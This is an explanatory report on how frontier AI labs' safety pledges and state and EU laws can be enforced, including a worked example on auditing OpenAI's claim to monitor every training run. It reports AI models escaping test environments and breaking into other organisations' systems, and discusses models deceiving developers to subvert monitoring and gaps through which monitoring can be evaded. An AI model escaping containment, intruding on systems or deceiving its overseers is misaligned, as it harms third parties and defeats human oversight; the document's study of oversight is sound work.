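# Enforcing AI Lab Safety Commitments: The Skills and Institutions It Takes

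## What AI labs have promised and who can hold them to it

A safety commitment is a promise by an AI company about how it will manage risk. Companies make some of these promises voluntarily and others because the law requires it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many since July 2023, when seven companies gave the White House a list of voluntary pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish rules for handling dangerous capabilities in their models. The newest pledge is a set of ten "Dumfries House Principles" for responsible development. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported on 4 December 2026 that the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with relations between Britain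 and the United States, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited interested parties to a meeting in Scotland.

Some of these promises are now legally enforceable. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers for breaking their own safety rules. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine AI model providers, and laws in New York and Illinois apply from 1 January 2027.

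### Terms

Suppose a company promises to test every new model, before release, for whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. That promise is a safety commitment. The company's safety framework is the published document that records which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Under its framework, the company might have to withhold a model that does too well on the biology test until filters block requests for help making biological weapons. The compliance function is the staff responsible for making sure the company meets its legal duties and follows its own rules. For example, a compliance employee might hold back a launch because nobody has run the biology test yet.

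In an audit, someone other than the people who did the work checks it against stated criteria. The auditor, often a private firm that the company pays, compares the test records with the framework and reports whether they match. In an inspection, an official directly examines a firm's premises, systems, records or staff. For example, a civil servant might open the test logs at the company's office and question the engineer who ran the tests. In supervision, officials oversee a firm continuously, can demand non-public information and have discretion over how to respond. A supervisor might ask for new biology test results every quarter and decide whether to handle a late test with a phone call or a formal order.

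Enforcement is everything people do to secure compliance with a rule once it exists. If a company skips a required test, enforcement includes discovering the omission, fining the company, and later checking whether it tested its next model. People often use the word to mean only the fine, but a fine depends on someone noticing the skipped test, which takes access and technical knowledge.

### The duties at the end of 2026

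The table lists the main texts that applied to frontier developers in December 2026 or were about to.

| Text and dates | Duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own safety frameworks (from 2023) | Whatever the company wrote | The company's own staff; outsiders at its invitation | None, unless a law covers the framework |
| White House accord (signed 29 September 2026; first deadlines 31 December 2026) | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor, an independent board committee | The team, the auditor and the committee, all of which the company sets up or hires | None |
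| California, SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Publish a framework and comply with it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; make no materially false statements about risk | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much as in California; incident reports within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
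| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028) | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit | An auditor that the company retains; the state emergency management agency; attorney general enforces | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026) | Evaluate the most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
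| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | A voluntary, more detailed way to meet the Act's duties | The AI Office | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |

Only the Californian and European laws bind anyone today. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap for such a statute, since President Trump opposes legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Three state laws fill part of the gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they are similar enough to amount to a de facto national standard, because developers deploy the same models everywhere.

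### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. "Super intelligence" here is the president's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page document, which calls on each company to run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team should verify that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent external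 auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems.

The clause on hacking followed recent disclosures by three labs. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed test incidents of their own.

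The September text contained no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

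By 31 January 2027 it is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

According to the White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are committed to the internal standards but "will aim to" hold the board meeting.

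The pledges remain voluntary, and as Stan pointed out, no date binds the auditors to finish their work. A company that signs a contract with an audit firm on 31 December has met its deadline, whatever the firm later does or finds. The order of the dates is also odd, because an audit is a check against criteria, yet the companies are due to hire auditors a month before their internal minimum standards are due. The companies did agree to meet regularly to work out common standards and practices, so this may improve. For now, an outsider checking whether a company had kept the accord could confirm that a team, a contract and a roadmap existed, but little else.

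According to Duball, the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He pointed to the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with bad actors, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. New York and Illinois have since built on SB 53's template, so its exact definitions matter.

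The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

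A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for such risks. The statute lists ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The company must describe "how" it approaches each topic, but the statute does not dictate the approach, so one company may set a looser threshold than another.

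SB 53 requires companies to "comply with" their own frameworks, which turns their promises into legal duties. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a company that fails to follow its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity. This is a clever way to regulate a technology that moves faster than legislators do, but it gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, since breaches of precise ones are easier to prove. A company can also rewrite its framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Whoever enforces SB 53 therefore has to know which version applied on a given day and judge whether a loosely worded promise was broken.

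Developers must also publish a report with each new model, and large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in it. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

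The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A materialised catastrophic risk counts if it does harm. The only category that requires no injury is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly committee summary, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. On a plain reading, an incident in which a model left its test environment and entered someone else's server, without hurting or deceiving anyone, would probably not be reportable, even though this kind of event prompted the accord.

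SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. A company that publicly misdescribed its handling of catastrophic risk in a report on the accord could therefore arguably break Californian law, even though the accord is voluntary. To prove a violation, the attorney general would need evidence of what the company did.

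The maximum fine of $1 million is small for the companies it covers. It equals 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and is negligible for the largest developers. The same Assembly summary shows that legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million. Fines for several violations could add up, however, and a public finding of dishonesty may harm a company more than the fine does. The first official reports on how the law is working are due soon. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must each publish one every year from 1 January 2027.

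### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) became law in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. It differs mainly in that it sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator.

Illinois went further than the other two states with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the yearly independent audit as the law's significant step beyond theirs. From 1 January 2027, the law protects whistleblowers and requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit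 start a year later.

The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the most detailed attempt so far to define what an outside auditor of an AI company should be. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. For security, it may ban copying, limit note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on site.

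The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes and explains any material deviations. The report also assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has named senior people to carry out its safety duties and given them real power. The report must disclose the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

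That last step is a weak point. The company chooses and pays the auditor. It also makes the redactions, within limits that the Act sets for trade secrets, security and the like. State officials may request the report, but the clause on requests gives them a version "with redactions", so they could end up judging a company's compliance from a document that the company has edited. However, the company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, so the evidence will still exist if someone with the power to demand it does so.

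The incident deadline is also stricter than California's. The 72 hours start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal rule instead of its own if the state has designated that rule as equivalent and the rule requires independent audits. The accord seems unlikely to qualify in its present form because it imposes no legal requirements.

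### The European Union

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models matters most here. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation, explains how to meet these requirements. Signatories to its safety and security chapter write a framework, much as in California, and give the AI Office a report on each model before release. Signing is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, but the Act binds all five whether or not they signed.

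Europe's maximum fines are much larger. A provider with yearly turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission also has broader investigative powers than any of the three state laws provide. It can demand documents, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model directly, through an interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to do so. It still needs people who know what to look for when they examine a model.

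### Who can act on a breach

In the United States, the official who can hold an AI lab to its promises is nearly always a state attorney general. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's comparison of the three state laws, Illinois and New York expressly bar private suits. California has no express bar, but it reserves civil penalties for its attorney general and lets employees sue over retaliation. Those employees may be the enforcers' best source. California's SB 53 protects staff who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only some workers. Illinois defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and amendments in California removed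 contractors from that state's definition.

Private litigants have tried other routes. Duball reports a class action in San Francisco that accuses OpenAI of breaking a California computer-crime statute after one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such suits come after harm, and they test whether a company broke the general law rather than whether it kept its safety promises.

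An attorney general's office employs lawyers, but proving that a developer broke its framework may mean showing that a capability test was too weak to find what it was meant to find, or that a monitoring system was switched off during a training run. Trump, defending self-policing in September, told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". The difficulty is real, but it is a poor reason to leave the companies to check themselves. The promises and laws already exist, but who can tell whether the companies are keeping them, and what must those people be able to do?

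## How enforcing a rule differs from drafting it

People who draft a rule need to know what the law permits, consult whoever the rule will affect, and foresee how firms and technology may change. People who enforce it have to find out what a particular company did, often from the company's own records, and then get it to behave differently. *Evolving Bank Supervision* (Hsu, 2024) compares regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving. Michael Hsu was then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks.

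*The Regulatory Craft* (2000), by Harvard professor Malcolm Sparrow, is about enforcement. In the opening chapter, which Brookings (2016) put online, he says the book is more about changing regulators' behavior than changing regulations, and more about management than law. He wrote it for any official with enforcement powers, including police and customs officers.

### The six steps

Enforcement involves six steps, and few people are good at all of them.

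| Step | Skill | Who tends to have it | The drafter's nearest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn the text into testable requirements | Restating a duty so that a record could prove or disprove it | An engineer, working with a lawyer | Legal analysis: choosing words that are valid and will last |
| 2. Choose where to look | Estimating where breaches are likely and harmful | An investigator who knows the industry | Foresight about the industry as a whole |
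| 3. Obtain evidence | Requesting records, questioning staff, testing systems | An investigator, with an engineer | Consulting people who want to be heard |
| 4. Judge what the evidence shows | Comparing facts with a criterion and noticing what is missing | An auditor, with an engineer | Legal analysis of what a text means |
| 5. Respond | Picking a remedy and, if necessary, proving the case | A litigator, or a case manager for anything short of court | Setting the range of penalties |
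| 6. Check the repair | Following one problem for months and testing again | A case manager, with an auditor | Little, since the drafter has usually moved on to another text |

A lab might promise "rigorous" testing for biological risks in its safety framework. The drafter may have had a good reason to choose that word, since a named test might be useless within a year. But an enforcer needs a yes or no answer on whether the lab kept its promise, so someone has to settle which tests would satisfy it, on which version of the model, and by what date. An engineer who has run such tests can propose these details, and a lawyer can say whether they would hold up in court.

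Sparrow is best known for his advice on where to look, "pick important problems and fix them". He wants agencies to find concentrations of risk or patterns of noncompliance and design a response to each. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2020), on one of his later books, contrasts this with agencies that design standing programmes and give frontline staff parts of them to deliver. An AI agency with a standing programme might visit every lab each quarter and work through the same list. An agency that followed Sparrow might notice that three labs had reported models leaving their test environments, and spend the whole quarter on test environments. According to ANZSOG's *Malcolm Sparrow tells NRCoP Conference how to be a problem-centric regulator* (2023), Sparrow admits that turning the slogan into working programmes is far harder than stating it. Hsu describes one difficulty from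 experience. In theory nobody should blame supervisors for trouble in an area their agency chose to leave alone, but in practice people expect them to know everything about every bank.

Consultation and evidence gathering both consist largely of talking to companies, but a company that answers a consultation wants the official to understand its position, while a company under inspection may prefer to say as little as possible. Hsu likens this part of supervision to investigative journalism and intelligence gathering, and thinks great supervisors differ from good ones in their ability to ask probing questions and draw out new information. At an AI lab, the questioner also needs technical knowledge, because it is hard to ask for a log without knowing it exists.

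Enforcement decisions are often not made by lawyers. According to *Regulatory Monitors*, a law review article on frontline officials, engineers at the Environmental Protection Agency and inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are among those who decide when and how to enforce the law. Litigators take over when a case goes to court. In November 2026, California's attorney general took OpenAI to court because the company's agents had broken out of their test environments at least 80 times, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The state wants a court order requiring safeguards. If it wins, someone will have to check whether the safeguards work, and litigators are not specifically trained to do that.

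### What happens in a bank examination

Bank supervisors have carried out all six steps for generations. The OCC alone has more than 160 years of experience. Hsu described their main tool, the examination, in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) after he had left office. It goes roughly like this:

1. The agency plans its year and decides which parts of which banks to examine. Most priorities carry over from the previous cycle.
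2. It assigns a team of up to a dozen examiners.
3. The team sends the bank requests for information.
4. The bank supplies material, and the two sides go back and forth over what it contains and what it means. The examiners follow up on gaps.
5. The examiners write up their analysis and document the support for each assessment, which means a lot of drafting and redrafting.
6. The agency issues findings to the bank. It can follow them with enforcement action.

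A bank examination can take six to twelve weeks. With a dozen people, a twelve-week examination takes 144 person-weeks, or about three years of one person's work. Hsu writes that the rigid structure deliberately makes it hard to cut corners, but also makes it hard to spend less effort on a small issue than on a big one. He would keep full examinations for the higher risks, use software to monitor checklist items and required documents, and have supervisors follow the bank's own risk reports and internal audits for issues in between.

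In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo stresses that bank supervisors look for unsafe practices that no regulation mentions, and that most of what they tell a bank is not legally binding. Banks usually comply anyway, partly because the agencies have stronger legal powers in reserve. An attorney general enforcing SB 53 has much less discretion, because they have to show that a developer violated the statute.

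### Judgement and checklists

Hsu's list of what a good examiner needs is mostly about character and judgement. He names curiosity, "a nose for b.s.", critical thinking, tolerance for tough conversations with bankers, situational awareness, good judgement, emotional intelligence, agility in communication and an unwavering commitment to public service. The only clearly technical item is fluency with numbers, especially ratios, and the list does not include legal analysis.

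Examiners gain the technical knowledge through training, and it takes upwards of five years to become a commissioned National Bank Examiner. Candidates pass a series of tests, including simulated meetings in which agency leaders play bankers and directors, and they watch senior staff deliver unwelcome messages to real bankers and directors. Hsu ran the agency, so his list is informed opinion, but he cites no study of which qualities predict good examinations. Most of the list would transfer to an AI lab, except the ratios. An AI inspector might instead need to understand computing budgets well enough to notice when the chips a company used do not fit the training runs it described.

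Inspectors need judgement even when they have a rule to apply. Bardach and Kagan made the classic case for this in *Going by the Book* (1982). They interviewed officials and regulated businesses across many American programmes and found that the usual methods of enforcement often produced "regulatory unreasonableness", in which a requirement that is sensible in general makes little sense in a particular case. They concluded that flexible enforcement works better than legalistic enforcement. Suppose that a framework requires a full set of biology tests for every new version of a model, and the company corrects a spelling mistake in the model's standing instructions. Technically that may be a new version, but an inspector who insisted on two weeks of tests would learn nothing and use up goodwill. The same inspector might pass a company that ran every required test but ran them badly.

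Their evidence has a weakness, because regulated businesses have an obvious reason to call requirements unreasonable. Companies can also persuade a flexible inspector more easily than a strict one. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an inspector would deal with the same people for years. That raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees rather than the public.

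Inspectors have their own reasons to follow procedure rigidly. Hsu observes that the public notices supervision only when something goes wrong, so supervisors who fear criticism rely on checklists their agency has already approved. A checklist gives every item equal weight, which draws attention away from the few that matter. Managers can make this worse. According to Tarullo, senior officials struggle to see what their frontline supervisors are doing, and when they respond by directing the work more closely, they may discourage the judgement they need. But an agency that leaves its inspectors alone cannot tell good judgement from laziness or favouritism.

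Jonathan Gould, who later took over the OCC, wants examiners to concentrate on material financial risk, a narrower focus than Hsu's. But like Hsu, he thinks that supervision depends on examiners' judgement. He told reporters that there is "no substitute for examiner judgement", according to American Banker's *OCC's Gould vows to 'refocus' bank supervision*.

### A worked example: does OpenAI monitor every run?

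OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own models for unauthorised behaviour. According to webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026), the company says its system covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The claim is a good example because it is so definite that a single unmonitored run would make it false.

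Outsiders have already attempted part of this work. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that focused largely on how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity an earlier version of the monitoring system covered. An inspector checking the present claim would start with its wording.

An inspector has to decide what counts as a run. If a training job crashes after two hours and an engineer restarts it from a saved copy, that could be one run or two. A ten-minute trial of new code might or might not count. The capability threshold is harder to apply, because a model improves during training and could start a run below the level of GPT-6 Astra and finish above it. The inspector has to ask who decides that a model has reached that level, which test they use, and whether monitoring starts before the result is in. For models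 that it rates below that level but above GPT-5.5 Thinking, OpenAI claims only to monitor "most workloads", so the same unmonitored run could be a breach or consistent with the claim, depending on the answers.

The wording also changed within three weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, said that the company's monitors track all activity by "frontier research models", according to EconoTimes. Both statements may describe the same system, but an inspector should get one definition in writing before counting anything.

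The inspector then asks for a list of every run in a given period and asks how the company compiled it. A list that comes from the monitoring system will omit any runs the system didn't cover but still look complete. A better source is a record kept for another purpose, such as the accounts for computing costs or the log of the scheduler (the software that assigns chips to jobs). The inspector can do what auditors call a test of completeness by picking jobs from the scheduler's log and looking for each one on the company's list.

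**What record proves monitoring.** A written policy proves only that someone wrote a policy. OpenAI lists four automated layers, starting with probes that read a model's internal activity and going up to automated investigations, with human responders after that. The inspector has to establish which layers must be running for a run to count as monitored, and how much of the model's activity they must cover. For each run under examination, the inspector could then compare:

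- the start and end times in the scheduler's log with the times in the monitor's log;
- the number of transcripts that the model produced with the number that the monitor read;
- each alert with the record of who dealt with it, and when.

A three-hour gap in the monitor's log could mean the monitor was off or somebody lost a file, and it takes an engineer to tell which. Other documents may help. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the company follows its own advice, an inspector can ask for that documentation too.

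The inspector can also test the monitor by staging a harmless imitation of a forbidden action, timing the response, and comparing it with the times OpenAI has reported. OpenAI said that when a model reached the live internet in September, its monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

### How many runs to check

Checking a run this thoroughly could take hours, so the inspector may have to take a sample. Let p be the share of runs on the list that had no monitoring, and let n be the number of runs that the inspector picks at random. The chance that one pick misses a breach is 1 − p. The chance that all n picks miss is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one breach is:

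1 − (1 − p)^n

If a share p of runs is unmonitored, an inspector who checks n runs at random has a (1 − p)^n chance of finding none of the unmonitored ones. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, (1 − p)^n must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The inspector therefore needs to check 59 runs if 5% are unmonitored, 299 if 1% are, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answers.

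The formula assumes a very long list. On a short list the inspector needs to check fewer runs, because each compliant run they rule out makes the next pick more likely to be a breach. For example, if five runs on a list of 500 are unmonitored, which is still a rate of 1%, 225 picks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

A clean sample cannot establish the claim that every run was monitored. If all 59 sampled runs had monitoring, the inspector can say that a breach rate of 5% or more would probably have shown up. But if one run in a thousand were unmonitored, a sample of 59 would miss the problem about 94% of the time. A program can check every run with little effort by comparing the scheduler's log with the monitor's log. The inspector can then save the sample for questions that a program cannot easily settle, such as whether the monitor was working properly while it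 was on.

The number of runs needed also depends on the inspector's skill. An inspector who recognises only half of the breaches in effect halves p, and so needs 119 runs instead of 59.

The inspector should also look where a breach is most likely. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A team that is short of chips before a deadline therefore has a motive to switch the monitoring off, so the inspector might examine the weeks before deadlines closely. The inspector has to check these runs in addition to the random sample, because the formula does not apply to runs chosen for a reason.

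This arithmetic works only if the company supplies a complete list. In the formula, p is the share of breaches among the runs on the list, which may differ from the share among all the runs that took place. Suppose a company carried out 1,000 runs, 50 of them without monitoring, and left those 50 off its list. The true rate is 5%, but p is zero on the list, so an inspector would find no breach even after checking all 950 listed runs. If the list omitted only 40 of the 50, a sample of 59 would find a breach a little under half the time, compared with 95% of the time for a complete list.

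This can happen without anyone lying. A team might never have connected its separate computer cluster to the monitor or to the system that produces the list. A dishonest company could get the same result deliberately, and could also try to influence which runs the inspector picks. The inspector should therefore test whether the list is complete before considering sample size, and should draw the sample only after the company has handed over the list.

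### When the inspector finds a breach

Suppose the inspector finds three unmonitored runs, all on one forgotten cluster. A lawyer must then determine whether any law covers the claim. Under SB 53, it would matter whether OpenAI had made the same promise in its safety framework, or whether the public statement was materially false, concerned catastrophic risk and lacked reasonable grounds. If the statement was true in October and a new cluster made it false in December, the case would be weak. A case manager who wrote to the company and set a deadline might get the cluster connected sooner than a litigator would.

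Once the company reports that it has fixed the problem, the inspector draws a new sample from later runs. The inspector also has to repeat the completeness test, because the list failed along with the monitoring.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then upgraded its monitoring and has published one test of it, run on a simulation of the incident. The company said the upgraded system could have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the designers knew the incident in detail when they upgraded the system. An outside inspector would want to see how well it detects an attack the designers had never seen.

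### Why drafters need enforcers' reports

Drafters and enforcers both have to read law closely and know enough about the technology to avoid asking for something impossible. Their work overlaps most at the first step of enforcement, when an inspector decides what counts as a training run and in effect writes a small rule.

The wording of a rule also affects how hard it is to enforce. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare specific rules, such as a duty to follow a named testing protocol, with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage companies to treat compliance as a formality. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely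 monitor compliance, and moving towards rules over time.

Their proposal depends heavily on enforcement staff. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, yet applying principles takes more of both than applying rules, so they also call for governments to build up regulatory capacity urgently. Someone also has to tell the drafters when a principle is ready to become a rule, and what the rule should contain. An inspector who has watched three companies count training runs in three different ways can tell a drafter which definition leaves the fewest gaps and what it would cost to apply. A drafter who relied on consultation would hear mainly from the companies, each of which would probably prefer its own definition.

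Reports of failed inspections, like reports of breaches, can help drafters improve a rule. If inspectors repeatedly can't check whether a company kept a promise because nobody saved the logs, the next version of the law can require companies to save them. California officials can pass on such lessons in their yearly reports on SB 53. The White House accord has no official enforcer, so nobody is responsible for reporting which of its clauses are impossible to check.

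## The enforcement pyramid in theory and in tests

An official who finds that a lab left three training runs unmonitored has to decide how hard to respond. A friendly phone call might fix the problem quickly, or it might teach the lab that breaches have no consequences. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which offers the best-known advice on this, recommends an enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher sanctions only if the firm does not cooperate. Most of the agency's work is persuasion, at the wide base of the pyramid, and few cases reach the harshest sanctions at the top.

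### Deterrence on its own

The main rival to the pyramid is pure deterrence, which assumes that a firm weighs up costs and nothing else. Let C be the cost of complying, F the sanction for a breach, and q the probability that the regulator detects and punishes it. The firm complies if:

q × F > C

Suppose a required test costs a lab $200,000, and the fine for skipping it is $1 million. The lab will run the test only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 20%. An agency can raise that chance by hiring better inspectors, and a legislature can raise the fine. *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) reports that Australia and several other countries drastically increased their sanctions for cartels because they assumed businesses calculate this way.

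Braithwaite came to doubt the assumption during years of fieldwork in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, where he interviewed managers and watched inspections. Some authorities never prosecuted nursing homes, so q × F was close to zero, yet managers often agreed to expensive improvements. They said the law required them, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Managers like these resent an inspector who treats them as cheats, and may stop cooperating. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes every violation also spends more time in court than in mines, while the companies teach each other how to fight the charges.

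Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion alone isn't enough, because firms that care only about money will exploit a regulator that never punishes. They cite Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to the 5% was credible. These figures have long been repeated, though they rest on one official's recollection. *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the Texas Law Review, calls Bowles's remark an aphorism and points out that nobody routinely collects comprehensive data on corporate compliance. The percentages for frontier developers are unknown, and there are so few of these companies that a single evader would be well over 5% of them.

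Supporters of deterrence have also moved towards the middle. Rechtschaffen (2000), writing about American environmental law, wanted to keep a system based on deterrence but make it more flexible, with mandatory disclosure alongside enforcement and more help for firms trying to comply.

### Two pyramids and a big gun

Ayres and Braithwaite's example pyramid has six levels: persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the firm's licence, and permanent loss of the licence. These particular sanctions wouldn't suit every industry, and they matter less than having enough sanctions at every level of severity. If a broadcasting regulator can respond to a breach only by taking a television station off the air, the public will accept that response only for the worst offences. The station's managers know this, so an extremely harsh law may deter very little. The heaviest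 sanction can also be too light for the worst offences, in which case a bold firm can find breaches that are profitable whatever the regulator does.

The regulator moves up the pyramid to harsher measures while a firm resists, and back down once the firm reforms. The top levels exist partly for firms that neither appeals to conscience nor fines will change. Revoking such a firm's licence will stop it from operating.

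A separate pyramid applies to a whole industry. It starts with self-regulation. If that fails, the government moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not. The next level is ordinary regulation with discretionary punishment, and the top level is regulation with automatic punishment. The threat of moving up gives an industry association a reason to discipline its own members.

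California's SB 53 closely resembles enforced self-regulation because it makes companies comply with frameworks they wrote themselves. But it doesn't require a regulator to ratify those frameworks, so a company can comply fully with a weak one. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at setting detailed rules. If so, ratifying frameworks would be a good use of regulators' time.

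Ayres and Braithwaite's most counterintuitive claim is about the top of the pyramid. They argue that the more severe a regulator's heaviest sanction is, the less often it will need to use any sanction. They call such an agency a "benign big gun". The idea came from Grabosky and Braithwaite's *Of Manners Gentle* (1986), a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies that drew on the views of their top managers. In one cluster of agencies, officials had enormous powers and almost never used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. This is suggestive, but the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others. An agency's powers may go unused because the threat of them makes everyone comply, or because the agency has given up on enforcement.

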